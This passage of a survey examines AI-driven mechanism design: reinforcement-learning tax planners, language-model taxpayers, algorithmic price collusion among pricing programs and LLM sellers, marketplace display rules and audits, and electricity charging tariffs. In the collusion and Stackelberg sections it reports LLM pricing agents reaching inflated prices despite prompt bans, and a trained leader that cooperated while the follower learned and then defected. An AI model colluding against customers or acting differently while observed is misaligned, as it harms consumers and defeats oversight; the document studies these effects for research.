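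The statistics have weaknesses too. The researchers dropped 14 of the 125 episodes because total production was below 1,000 coins. Many of these probably involved bad connections, but taxes also affect production, so dropping them could hide a tax schedule's worst results. In the first batch, the researchers tested the differences person by person, although the four people in an episode share a single value of equality times productivity, which makes the sample look larger than it is. In the second batch, they avoided this problem by comparing groups, but they had only about 17 groups.

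### A planner that doesn't need to watch

The planner in these experiments is a neural network that adjusts its tax rates every tax year based on its observations. *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) replaced all of these observations with ones and retrained the planner. Its performance did not change over three runs.

The planner could therefore have chosen seven fixed numbers at the start. A government can publish a fixed schedule in advance and commit to it more easily, and workers have no reason to work less this year to get lower rates next year. The result also suggests that the training was more elaborate than the problem required. Gasztowtt and colleagues compared methods on three other simulated games, and in two of them a very simple rule matched or beat the AI Economist's method. The rule usually repeats the best incentives found so far and occasionally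 tries others at random.

In their own method, a language model proposes each new set of incentives from a prompt that describes the game and lists the incentives tried so far with their results. The researchers let the followers adapt to each proposal before scoring it. In two of the three games, selfish players overuse a shared resource, and in the third, players have to cooperate to open a door. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both small models from 2024, found good incentives in fewer trials than five other methods, while giving up little in final performance.

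Needing fewer trials would matter a great deal to a real government, which can't test a thousand tax schedules. But the language models may have had help that a finance ministry would not get, because the test games are published and the models' training data could have included descriptions of what works in them. The comparison also left out the house-building economy, so it doesn't show that a language model would set better income taxes there.

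### Language models as taxpayers

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models as both the workers and the tax planner. One hundred copies of Llama 3.1 8B played workers with different life stories and different skills, which were fitted to US census data. Each worker chose to work between 0 and 100 hours a week, and one more copy set the tax rates. *TaxAgent* (2025) also replaces fixed rules of behaviour with language-model agents and adjusts the tax rates as they respond.

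In the experiment, the planner did worse when it changed tax rates before the workers had finished adjusting to the previous ones. With tax years of 8 steps, it reached only 62 per cent of the best attainable welfare for this reason. It reached 85 per cent with 64 steps and 90 per cent with 128, and longer years brought no further gain.

The language-model planner produced lower welfare than the Saez approach, although Karten and colleagues claim the opposite in their abstract. With the seven US tax brackets, the planner raised welfare by 93 per cent over actual US rates, and the Saez benchmark raised it by 114 per cent. They found that benchmark by searching among schedules near the planner's own solution, so it wasn't independent of the planner. With three brackets, a more standard version of the Saez formula also produced higher welfare than the planner.

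Even the 93 per cent figure depends on the size of a penalty that the researchers chose. In that test a language model judged whether each character would be satisfied with its taxes, and a dissatisfied worker lost utility. The researchers set the penalty so that getting one bracket wrong would halve a worker's utility. For one worker they show, the penalty fell from about 30,000 units to almost nothing by the end. Much of the measured gain therefore probably comes from taxes that the judge thought an entrepreneur or a teacher would accept.

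The prompts partly determined how the workers responded. One included the advice that the worker needed to work more because cutting its hours had lowered its utility. A model that follows this advice will move towards the best number of hours, but so would a few lines of ordinary code. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how language models respond to taxes when they must work out for themselves whether to work more or less.

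### A thousand households and a nineteen-fold gain

With a large population, a planner can't keep track of every household's effect on every other. Mi, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Macroeconomic Policies based on Microfoundations*, use a mean-field approximation, in which each household responds to the distribution of households and not to particular neighbours. The government's estimate of a tax's value becomes an average over households:

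> Q ≈ (1/N) Σ q(government's state and action, household i's state and action).

The function q stays the same size whether N is 10 or 1,000. All households share one policy and differ only in their circumstances, such as wealth. Training alternates between the planner and the households, as in Ivanov and colleagues' method for contracts. The approximation suits a national income tax better than it suits a four-person economy, because no single household in a national economy can move prices. It would miss the effect of one dominant buyer on particular sellers.

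A later version of the method handles 1,000 households. In TaxAI, a simulator of households and a government, the planner achieved four times the GDP reached under the Saez tax and nineteen times that under the 2022 US federal income tax, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026).

Greater willingness to work can't plausibly explain a gain of that size. The top US federal rate is 37 per cent, so abolishing it would raise the share that the highest earners keep from 63 to 100 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.87, their income would rise by about half. A nineteen-fold rise would need an elasticity above 6.

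Accumulated wealth is a more likely cause. If one tax lets households save and invest more, a small difference in growth compounds, and an extra 3 percentage points a year becomes a nineteen-fold difference after a century. The gain then depends heavily on how long the simulation runs and how it turns savings into output. The ratio can also be large because the simulated economy does unusually badly under US rates. The real economy operates under those rates, and there is no good reason to think that a different income tax would multiply its output by nineteen. The result is useful for comparing training methods within TaxAI, but not for estimating what a tax reform would achieve.

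### What counts as a good outcome

Equality times productivity sounds neutral, but it contains a strong judgement. For four workers with coins x₁ to x₄, from poorest to richest, the definitions reduce to

> equality × productivity = 2x₁ + (4/3)x₂ + (2/3)x₃.

The richest worker's coins have no direct effect on the planner's objective, because one more coin for that worker raises productivity but lowers equality by just enough to cancel the gain. That worker still affects the objective indirectly, by paying tax and buying from others. The objective also leaves out labour, so a tax schedule gets no credit for giving people more rest.

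The table compares three invented outcomes.

| Schedule | Coins after tax | Total | Equality × productivity | Poorest worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100, 150, 250, 1,000 | 1,500 | 567 | 100 |
| Moderate tax | 200, 220, 300, 580 | 1,300 | 893 | 200 |
| Everything shared | 210 each | 840 | 840 | 210 |

The best tax schedule depends on the measure. The total is highest with no tax, the product is highest with the moderate tax, and a government that cares only about the poorest would share everything.

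In the simulations, the ranking of tax schedules also depended on the measure used. Zheng and colleagues found that the Saez schedule always beat the US federal one on the utility measure, but often lost to it on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), which tests a newer planner in the same economy, uses equality times productivity as its indicator of social welfare. One rival to that planner increased equality but scored lower because production fell sharply. A government that cared more about equality might have preferred the rival.

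A trained planner can optimise whichever measure the researchers choose, which is an advantage over a formula derived for one family of objectives. But "the best tax" has no meaning until somebody has chosen the measure. Karten and colleagues tried leaving that judgement to a majority of the workers, who elected a planner each year. In a run with three workers, two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about a quarter less utility.

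### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that people change their behaviour when the rules change, so economists were wrong to predict the effects of new policies, as they commonly did, by assuming that people would behave as they had under the old ones. For example, if a government measures how much people work when tax rates are steady, it can't use the result to predict what happens once workers find that they can save tax by bunching their income into alternate years.

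Zheng and colleagues claim that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the workers learn new behaviour whenever the taxes change. The claim is half right, in that the simulations don't carry old behaviour over to new rules. This matters, as the workers who learned to time their income show. Mi and colleagues take the critique as the starting point for their method.

But the workers can adapt only in ways that the simulator allows. In the house-building economy, each worker's skill never changes. In a real country, high taxes on skilled work might lead fewer people to spend years in training, so a tax schedule that looked good at first would slowly reduce the skills it relied on. The researchers chose the value of an extra coin and the labour needed to build a house to produce sensible behaviour and a roughly American income distribution, without measuring how real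 people weigh money against effort. Many combinations of these two values could produce the same income distribution today but quite different responses to a new tax.

Karten and colleagues suggest that elections reduce the problem because the rules can change along with the economy. Elections don't help much, though, since the workers' preferences still come from the prompts.

The critique has less force when the followers really are programs. A platform that wants to charge fees to trading bots could let the same bots learn under the proposed fees in its simulator, so it would not have to guess their preferences. Karten and colleagues mention economies of software agents as one reason for their work, although their workers were language models simulating people.

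### Taxpayers who hide income or leave

Workers in the house-building economy can't conceal income or move away, and those in *LLM Economist* can only change their hours. Both restrictions make high taxes look better than they would be in a real economy.

Suppose that under the table's moderate tax, the three poorer workers earn 450 coins themselves and receive 270 from the richest worker's tax. If the richest worker leaves, the other three have at most 450 between them. Equality can't exceed 1, so the product can't exceed 450, which is below the 567 reached with no tax. The moderate tax still has a higher expected product than no tax unless the chance of the richest worker leaving is above about 74 per cent.

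A lead over another tax is much easier to lose. If the moderate tax starts 16 per cent ahead of a rival under which the richest worker would stay, a 28 per cent chance that this worker leaves under the moderate tax cancels the lead. One person's departure matters far less in a real country, but it still reduces the lead. The 2020 planner's schedule was particularly vulnerable to departures because its top rate was higher than that of either the Saez or the US federal schedule.

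When people respond to higher tax rates by hiding income as well as working less, reported income becomes more elastic and the best tax rate falls. In the earlier Saez example, an elasticity of 0.4 gave a best rate of 50 per cent. If hiding income raises the elasticity to 0.8, the best rate falls to 33 per cent. A planner trained in a simulator where workers can change only how much they work would set the tax far too high, and it could not discover the mistake there.

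These omissions undermine the published tax schedules more than they undermine the training method. Researchers could add an action for hiding income, with some chance of an audit, and let the workers learn when hiding income leaves them better off. The planner already handled workers who timed their income, and it might handle this too. But the schedule it produced would then depend on how likely an audit is, how much a fine hurts and how hard it is to move abroad, all of which have to be estimated from data on real taxpayers.

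## A marketplace that sets display rules for pricing algorithms

Unlike a tax planner, an online marketplace can steer its sellers without taking or paying money, because it decides which offers customers see. Hidden offers sell nothing, so a rule that hides expensive offers reduces what sellers earn from high prices. Researchers have proposed such rules as a remedy for algorithmic collusion, in which pricing programs that learn by trial and error settle on prices above the competitive level without an agreement between their owners.

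### How two programs learn to overcharge

The standard experiment comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In the basic version, two sellers each offer one product that costs 1 to make, and they set prices at the same time, round after round. The share of customers who buy from the first seller is

> exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

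where p₁ and p₂ are the prices and the final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The products differ slightly, so a seller that charges a little more than its rival loses only some of its customers. Consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, is 0.25 times the logarithm of the expression in square brackets. These formulas give the following results:

| Price both sellers charge | Profit of each seller | Consumer surplus |
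|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (cost) | 0 | 1.18 |
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0.72 |
| 1.70 | 0.304 | 0.51 |
| 1.92 (highest joint profit) | 0.337 | 0.33 |

At the competitive price, neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone.

The sellers are programs trained by Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimate for every price it could charge after every pair of prices in the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 such pairs, so the table has 3,375 entries. With typical settings, the program moves the entry it has just used 15 per cent of the way towards

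> profit this round + 0.95 × the highest estimate for the next round.

It mostly charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random, and it does so less and less often.

Nisan and Zerah (2026) report in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that the programs usually captured roughly 70 per cent of the gap between competitive profit and the highest joint profit, which corresponds to a price of about 1.70 in the table. The programs never communicated. Calvano and colleagues found that a price cut set off a period of punishment, after which prices gradually rose again. The result held when costs or demand differed between sellers, when the number of sellers changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

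The punishment makes a high price more profitable to keep than to cut. If both sellers charge 1.70, one can raise its profit for a round from 0.304 to 0.321 by cutting its price to 1.58. But if the cut leads to even one round at the competitive price, that seller earns only 0.223 in that round and loses more than four times what it gained.

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that Q-learners can lock in a high price by accident, without any punishment for undercutting. If they all happen to charge that price throughout the experimental phase, they learn that it is profitable but never learn that they would earn more by undercutting. They can get stuck at the competitive price in the same way, so the outcome depends on which prices they happen to try. The proof establishes a lower bound on the probability of lock-in from a single sequence of experiments, so it gives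 little indication of how often lock-in happens in practice.

Economists call collusion genuine when punishment sustains the high price, and spurious when the programs have failed to find a profitable price cut. More thorough experimentation should end spurious collusion, but genuine collusion could survive it. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Assad and colleagues that margins at German petrol stations were higher where stations had adopted pricing software. This association does not show which kind of collusion, if either, was involved.

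### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in 2024 that commercial language models also collude when they set prices in this kind of market. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes such sellers as quickly reaching high prices without communicating or being told to coordinate. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording affected how high prices went, and the models' written plans mentioned the risk of starting a price war. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues also implanted reasoning in the models to test its effect on behaviour. Researchers can rerun a program from the same point with different reasoning, which they can't do with a human manager.

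*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that collusion is strongest between identical, patient models, and that differences between sellers weaken it. A check with GPT-5-mini, a closed model from OpenAI, showed the same pattern. But a difference in model size alone did not weaken collusion and could even strengthen it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

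A marketplace would be unwise to rely on telling the models not to collude, because it doesn't write its sellers' prompts and such instructions don't work consistently. In the same experiments, a simple instruction of this kind affected the sellers' prices. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes another experiment in which a ban written into the prompt didn't reduce collusion, while a mechanism that enforced the ban did.

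### Learning rules that end at the competitive price

Nisan and Zerah looked for learning programs that cannot collude in this market. They call a program domination-avoiding if it learns to stop choosing any action that has nearly always earned less than some other action. Their proof rules out prices step by step. If no seller can charge more than 2.10, a price of 1.72 earns more than any higher price whatever the rival does, so both programs eventually stop charging more than 1.72. Then 1.58 earns more than any higher price that remains. The limit next falls to about 1.52, then 1.49, and approaches the competitive price of 1.47. The same reasoning rules out very low prices.

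Many well-known learning programs are domination-avoiding, including several no-regret learners (programs whose average payoff ends up no worse than that of the best fixed action). But Nisan and Zerah also construct no-regret learners that reach arbitrarily high prices when customers must buy something.

The result does not apply to Q-learning because Q-learning takes future profit into account. A Q-learner can learn that a price cut raises profit today but loses more later, while a domination-avoiding program cannot give up an immediate gain for a later one. Two firms whose Q-learning programs earn 0.304 a round have no reason to switch to domination-avoiding programs that would earn 0.223, so somebody else has to require the change or make collusion unprofitable.

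### Showing only the cheapest offer

A marketplace can make collusion unprofitable through its display rule, which specifies which sellers it will show for each combination of prices. The best-known example is Amazon's "buy box", which promotes particular offers. The platform announces the whole rule and commits to it before the sellers adapt, as the leader does in a reverse Stackelberg game. The rule affects the sellers' rewards by changing how much they sell at each price.

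Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest wrote two such rules by hand in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*. Under price-directed prominence, the platform shows only the cheaper seller and breaks ties at random. If both sellers charge 1.70, each is displayed half the time and earns 0.269 a round on average. A seller that cuts its price to 1.65 gets all the display space and earns 0.521, almost twice as much. Without the rule, the best available price cut would raise its profit by only 6 per cent.

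Undercutting is much more profitable under this rule, but a learning seller may still hold back if it expects a price war. The second rule, dynamic price-directed prominence, also uses past prices to choose which seller to show. Under it, charging no more than cost is an equilibrium of the repeated game if the sellers give the right weight to future profits.

Both rules give customers only one product to choose from. In the formula for consumer surplus, losing one of two equally priced products hurts customers as much as a price rise of 0.25 × log 2, or about 0.17. Customers are therefore as well off with two products at the competitive price of 1.47 as with one at 1.30. Hiding a seller benefits them only if it lowers prices by more than 0.17.

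### A cap on the prices that customers see

In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) use a threshold rule to keep both products on display. The platform shows every seller whose price is at or below a threshold. The threshold is the same for all sellers but may depend on the prices they have posted.

They prove that a threshold just above cost brings consumer surplus as close to its maximum as the platform likes. Suppose the threshold is 1.10. A seller that charges more than that sells nothing, and one that charges its cost of 1 makes no profit. Between the two, a seller's profit goes on rising with its price as long as

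> price − cost < 0.25 / (1 − the seller's share of customers).

Near a price of 1.10, the right-hand side is about 0.49 and the margin is at most 0.10, so each seller wants to charge as much as the rule allows. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both to charge 1.10. In a repeated game, they will therefore charge 1.10 in the last round whatever happened earlier. This means neither seller can use its last-round price to punish the other for what it did in the round before, so both charge 1.10 in that round too, and the same argument applies back to the first round. Consumer surplus is 1.08, compared with 0.51 when both sellers charge 1.70.

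Colluding sellers would do no better, because the threshold stops them from selling above 1.10 and their joint profit is highest at 1.10 among the remaining prices.

This solution depends on knowing the sellers' cost. If the cost rises from 1 to 1.38, sellers lose money at every price the platform will display. They set prices too high to be displayed, so customers see nothing to buy and consumer surplus falls to zero. If the cost falls to 0.90, the sellers still charge 1.10 and keep the whole saving. Brero and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to look for a rule that discourages collusion but tolerates higher prices when costs justify them.

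### Scoring a rule after the sellers have adapted

Their method treats the search for a rule as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is an MDP in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state. The platform sees the posted prices but not what the sellers have learned. Each training episode has three steps:

1. The platform applies a display rule. The sellers start experimenting afresh and learn for 50,000 rounds, during which the platform receives no reward.
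2. The sellers stop learning and continue to set prices for 30 rounds. The platform's reward is the consumer surplus in these rounds.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the rule to raise that reward, and a new episode begins.

Brero and colleagues call this a Stackelberg POMDP. They prove that, if the first two steps are long enough, the best policy in this process is also the best display rule for a platform whose sellers respond using Q-learning.

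The rule has to stay the same within an episode. When the platform's choices varied at random between rounds, the sellers could not learn which prices would get them shown, and the trained rules did no better than the hand-written ones. Brero and colleagues solved this by having the platform store its choice for each combination of prices and repeat it until the episode ended.

They also had to stop the platform from behaving differently while the sellers were learning. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show why with a five-round prisoner's dilemma. A leader that could tell when the follower was learning cooperated during that phase, then defected once the score counted. It received 0 per round, compared with −0.8 for leaders that couldn't tell, but it had fooled the follower with a policy it then abandoned.

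Platforms trained in the Stackelberg POMDP reached the highest customer surplus possible in the test, slightly above 0.94, with both sellers always on display and charging the lowest profitable price. The two hand-written rules produced more surplus than having no rule, and the dynamic version did better than the other, but neither matched the trained rules. The hand-written rules display only one product, which limits customer surplus to 0.77 even at the lowest profitable price.

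The victory is not very impressive, because the sellers had only five prices to choose from. A fixed threshold could therefore have only six different effects, and the platform could have tried all six. Brero and colleagues also scored the hand-written rules after the sellers had fully settled, whereas sellers facing the trained rules had learned for only 50,000 rounds. Those sellers would still have been picking random prices about 60 per cent of the time, so the researchers switched off experimentation for the scoring. This difference in scoring probably had little effect on the final comparison, since the trained rules left the sellers only one profitable price.

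### Learning without the sellers' private data

In the first tests, part of the training algorithm could read the sellers' Q-tables and experimentation rates, which no real marketplace could do. When Brero and colleagues removed this access, the platform still found optimal rules, and with a fixed threshold the results varied less between runs. They suggest that the threshold alone is enough to predict an episode's outcome, so the private data may only have made learning harder. The method also worked when sellers restarted their learning at random times, and when the platform did not know how much customers valued the products.

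Even so, a marketplace could not train this way on its live site. Training took 50 million steps, or about a thousand episodes. If sellers changed their prices every minute, each episode would last 35 days and training would take 95 years. The marketplace would have to train in a simulator, and the results would depend on how well the simulated sellers matched the real ones.

### Why side-by-side training gives the wrong signal

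A platform could instead learn alongside its sellers and receive consumer surplus as a reward in every round. Brero and colleagues tried this, and the resulting rules did no better than dynamic price-directed prominence.

The earlier example suggests a reason. Suppose both sellers charge 1.70 and the platform lowers its threshold to 1.10. The platform then hides both products, so surplus immediately drops from 0.51 to zero. Surplus rises to 1.08 only after the sellers learn to cut their prices. A platform that judges the change by the first rounds will conclude that the tighter threshold was a mistake and undo it. The AI Economist's planner also learned while its workers were still learning, although Zheng and colleagues reduced the problem by training the workers first.

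Gerstgrasser and colleagues used a small game to isolate the effect of timing. The leader and the follower each choose A or B, and both gain by choosing the same action. The leader gets 2 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B. The follower gains almost nothing from A and more from B, so it is slow to learn to match a leader that keeps choosing A. When training ignored the leader's rewards while the follower was learning, the leader got 2 in all 25 runs. When training counted those rewards, the leader got 2 in only 5 runs and ended up choosing B in the other 20. When the leader also lost 5 for a mismatch, it did not keep choosing A in any of the 25 runs.

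The leader's learning algorithm should ignore rewards from the learning period but still give credit to the leader's actions in that period, because they shape the follower's response. In another minimal game, an algorithm that gave credit to those actions reached a payoff of 0.99 out of a possible 1. One that gave credit only to actions in the scored phase drove the leader's payoff down to 0.01, because it accounted for the direct effect of the leader's actions but not their effect through the follower, which in this game worked in the opposite direction.

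However, ignoring the learning period is sometimes wrong, because customers shop while the sellers adapt. A platform that expects adaptation to take months has good reason to count what customers lose in the meantime.

### When the platform does not know the sellers' costs

To make their rules less fragile, Brero and colleagues replaced the sellers' prices with random ones in 40 per cent of the scored rounds. They trained the rules on sellers with a cost of 1, then tested them on sellers with costs of 1.38 and 1.67. Even with the modified training, a fixed threshold left customers with nothing at the new costs. A threshold that depended on the posted prices did much better. It displayed sellers with higher prices when costs were high, and still held prices down when the cost was 1.

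Gerstgrasser and colleagues included hidden costs from the start. The sellers share a cost of either 1 or 1.5, with equal probability, and only they know which. They can choose from 15 prices, and the platform has to pick one rule for both cases. The table shows average consumer surplus in fresh tests.

| Display rule | Cost 1 | Cost 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 1.55 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
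| Undercutting between 1.31 and 1.55 | 0.828 | 0.643 | 0.736 |
| Learned rules, mean of 25 runs | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.697 |
| Learned rule with the best validation score | 0.867 | 0.643 | 0.755 |

The fixed threshold has to be high enough for sellers with a cost of 1.5, so sellers with a cost of 1 also charge 1.55, above their competitive price of 1.47. The threshold limits their collusion but does not end it.

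The undercutting rule, in the second row, is simple enough to write by hand. If both prices are at or below 1.31, the platform shows both sellers. Otherwise it shows only the cheaper one, or both if they tie, and it never shows a price above 1.55. Low-cost sellers therefore have a strong reason to undercut each other until they reach 1.31. They stop there because a further cut to 1.24 would reduce a seller's profit from 0.152 to 0.133. Customers get low prices and can still choose between both products. High-cost sellers can still trade at 1.55.

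On average, the learned rules beat the fixed threshold by 8.4 per cent but did worse than the undercutting rule. Five of the 25 training runs produced rules that were worse than the fixed threshold, but a platform with a good simulator could discard those and keep the best. The best rule matched the undercutting rule when costs were high. When costs were low, it brought both prices to 1.31 in all 25 tests, while the undercutting rule did so in 20. The best rule treated some unequal pairs of prices differently, which changed what the sellers learned while experimenting.

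That advantage may be specific to Q-learning. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave sellers that learn in other ways for future work, and neither they nor Brero and colleagues tested their rules on language models. The undercutting rule is simple enough for a platform to explain to its sellers in three sentences.

### A regulator that did worse than collusion

Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin also trained a program to restrain learning sellers, in a simulated electricity market. Brero and colleagues report that it failed, leaving welfare lower than collusion did. They point out that Abada and Lambin did not set up the problem as a Stackelberg game. It is unclear whether this caused the failure, because the two studies also simulated different markets.

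In the marketplace model, an intervention can easily do more harm than the collusion it is meant to stop, because high prices mostly move money from customers to sellers. Total welfare, measured as consumer surplus plus profits, is 1.117 when both sellers charge 1.70 and 1.175 when a threshold holds them to 1.10. The threshold raises total welfare by only about 5 per cent, although it more than doubles consumer surplus. If it also left the page empty in one round out of 20, the gain in total welfare would disappear.

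### What the marketplace wants

Brero and colleagues and Gerstgrasser and colleagues both assume that the platform wants to maximise consumer surplus. A marketplace that lives on commission may want something else. Suppose it takes 15 per cent of the value of every sale, and leave aside any effect of the commission on the sellers' prices. Per potential customer, it earns:

| Price both sellers charge | Commission |
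|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.163 |
| 1.47 | 0.208 |
| 1.70 | 0.222 |
| 1.92 | 0.211 |

This marketplace earns the most commission at a price of about 1.73, close to the price the colluding programs reached. It would lose more than a quarter of its income by imposing the threshold that is best for its customers. It would object to collusion only if prices went well above 1.73.

A platform that charged a fixed fee per sale would prefer low prices, because they increase sales. A platform that charges commission could also have a reason to keep prices down if customers would otherwise leave for other marketplaces. But the training method works for any objective, so a platform could use the same Stackelberg POMDP to find the display rule that maximises its commission. Customers would have trouble telling from the page which objective the platform had chosen.

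In the example, a threshold of 1.10 reduces each seller's profit from 0.304 to 0.049, and a real seller with fixed costs might close. Gerstgrasser and colleagues acknowledge that such rules can cut profits or shut sellers out, and recommend that designers choose the objective openly and audit it with the people it affects.

### Auditing prices instead

A regulator that doesn't trust the platform could examine the sellers' prices directly. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) develops a statistical test that measures a seller's calibrated regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing each price it charged with a better one. A competing seller's prices are already close to its best response, so its regret is low. If both sellers charge 1.70, each has a regret of about 0.017 per round, because it earns about 0.304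 and could have earned 0.321 by charging 1.58.

The audit needs no access to the program and no evidence of intent. It would catch both genuine and spurious collusion, since a seller that never discovered a profitable price cut also has high regret. An earlier version required every seller to charge every possible price with some probability, so that the auditor could estimate what each price would have earned. The refined version drops this requirement. For prices the seller never charged, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the data, and the seller passes if even that is low.

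A weaker test would compare the seller's profit only with that of the best single price. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which both sellers pass this test while charging inflated prices in a substantial share of rounds. One seller manipulates the other's learning program, and both gain. In his review *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) explains that programs with low regret of the stronger kind prevent this manipulation.

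The audit shares a weakness with display rules because both depend on knowing sellers' costs. A price of 1.70 is a competitive response for a seller whose cost is 1.26, so if the auditor knows only that costs are between 1 and 1.30, a colluding seller with a cost of 1 can charge 1.70 and pass. Hartline and colleagues found that simulated Q-learners failed the audit when the auditor had a narrow, accurate range of costs but passed when the range extended far above the true cost. Similarly, in 3 of the 25 low-cost tests of the undercutting rule, the sellers ended up charging 1.55, as high-cost sellers would.

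An audit can cover markets that have no central platform, such as petrol stations, and it leaves the decision to someone who earns no commission. But it works only after customers have paid the inflated prices, and it needs legal force, whereas a marketplace can change its display rule overnight. The display rule is the better tool if the marketplace wants low prices, but an outside audit is safer if its income depends on high ones.

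### The law on collusion without communication

According to Hartline and colleagues, as of January 2025 courts in the United States and many other jurisdictions could find firms liable for collusion only if the firms had overtly communicated. Firms whose programs reached high prices by tracking each other's prices, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did, were therefore not breaking the law.

In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software to landlords, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents. That argument depends on the software being a channel of communication, so it would not apply to independent programs that share no information.

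American competition law has two ways to deal with a suspect practice. A per se rule bans it whatever its effects in a particular case. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs the practice's purpose and its effects in its market. San Francisco adopted a per se ban on algorithmic rent-setting in 2024. Hartline and colleagues criticise the ban because it also excludes programs that would make the market more competitive. They would make passing the audit the per se requirement, and use the rule of reason to decide which costs a seller can plausibly claim. Other proposals would have regulators inspect the program's code, run it on test cases or require sellers to attach a monitoring program. For language models, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* suggests that regulators may also need to examine the prompts and the models' written reasoning.

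## Tariffs and tolls for automated chargers and vehicles

Electricity suppliers already send prices to machines that optimise against them. A driver plugs in an electric car and tells an app when it has to be ready, and the app picks the cheapest hours to charge. The supplier is the leader, the app is the follower, and the tariff contains the reward parameters. Researchers have tested tariffs like this in real homes, so the evidence on charging is better than that on tax planners or display rules. The evidence on roads still comes from simulation.

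### Moving prices and fixed functions

An operator can repeatedly adjust a price, with the follower responding each time, or it can publish a function that sets what the follower pays or earns for each action in each condition and keep that function fixed for months. A fixed function lets the follower react as soon as conditions change, whereas with an adjusted price the system recovers from a disturbance only as fast as the operator updates the price.

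Matt, Bolognani and Dörfler (2026), in *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control*, study incentives set by a fixed function of the system's condition. The leader must design the function so that, in every condition the system may reach, the behaviour the leader wants is also in the follower's interest. The Swiss transmission operator already uses such a function to pay power plants and local grid companies for helping to hold the voltage steady. The payment depends on the voltage at that moment.

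In one of Matt and colleagues' numerical examples, the leader wants a quantity x to stay at 1. Each period x falls to 0.4 of its previous value, plus whatever the follower adds, u. Adding u costs the follower Ru², where R is private information. The leader pays c(1 − x) for each unit added, so the price rises as x falls further below its target. A follower that looks only at the current period adds

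> u = c(1 − x)/(2R).

The leader's cost in each period is (1 − x)² plus the payment. Over a long run, this cost is lowest when c = 1/0.6, or about 1.67. With that c and R = 1, x settles at 0.58 and the leader's cost is 0.42 per period, compared with 1 if it pays nothing. The follower always stops short of the target because the payment falls to zero there.

The best c is the same if R is 2, although x then settles at only 0.41. A follower with a higher cost R does less, but the leader also pays it less, and the two effects cancel. Matt and colleagues point out that a leader planning for a long horizon can therefore set the function without knowing R. In their simulations, the best c depended less on R as the horizon grew.

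The leader still needs to know that R isn't too low. Below about 0.6, the follower reacts so strongly that it overshoots. At R = 0.5, each swing around the resting point is 27 per cent larger than the last, so the system never settles. Together, two followers with R = 1 respond exactly like one with R = 0.5, so a function that works for one machine can fail when a second identical machine joins. Matt and colleagues leave the case of several followers to later work.

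They also leave out followers that plan ahead. Here the follower earns more per unit when x is low, so a patient follower has a reason to keep it low. By adding a steady 0.22 per period, it would hold x at 0.37 and earn one and a half times as much as the short-sighted follower.

### When a straight line is enough

Announcing a function makes this a reverse Stackelberg game. The leader could announce any function, but finding the best one is NP-hard in general. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2016) show this in *Optimal affine leader functions in reverse Stackelberg games* and examine when an affine function is sufficient.

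A leader that sets one number, such as a payment, first picks the combination of payment and action it wants. Some set of combinations is at least as good for the follower as this one. The leader needs a line that passes through its chosen point and touches this set nowhere else, so that every other point on the line is worse for the follower. Such a line exists only if the chosen point is on the outer edge of the set after any dents are filled in, and not in the middle of a flat stretch of that edge. The payment must also matter to the follower at that point, which is always true of money.

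Suppose a charger wastes energy at low power, so that charging at half power is worth 1 to its owner and charging at full power is worth 3. The operator wants the owner to choose half power. No price proportional to power can achieve this, because full power would cost twice as much as half power. The owner would then prefer half power to full power only if the half-power price were above 2, and would prefer it to not charging only if that price were below 1. A price of 0.50 for half power and 3 for full power works, because the owner gains 0.50 at half power and nothing from either alternative.

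A straight-line rule is enough when each extra unit is worth less to the follower than the one before, as with the earlier harm tax. Previous research proved that such a rule is enough for smooth quadratic objectives, and Groot and colleagues extend the result to objectives with corners and dents away from the outcome the leader wants. They assume the leader knows the follower's objective completely, but a supplier knows less than that about its customers.

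### A thousand chargers with the same best response

A tariff that works well for each machine on its own can cause problems when many machines respond to it together. If 1,000 car chargers of 7 kW all start when a cheap rate begins at 00:30, demand jumps by 7 MW at once. If each car needs two hours of charging and the cheap rate lasts until 05:30, spreading the charging evenly over that period would reduce the draw to 2.8 MW.

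An owner pays the same for any start between 00:30 and 03:30, so the tariff gives owners no incentive to stagger charging. This is another tie that followers may break in a way that is bad for the leader, since thousands of apps may all start charging at the first cheap minute.

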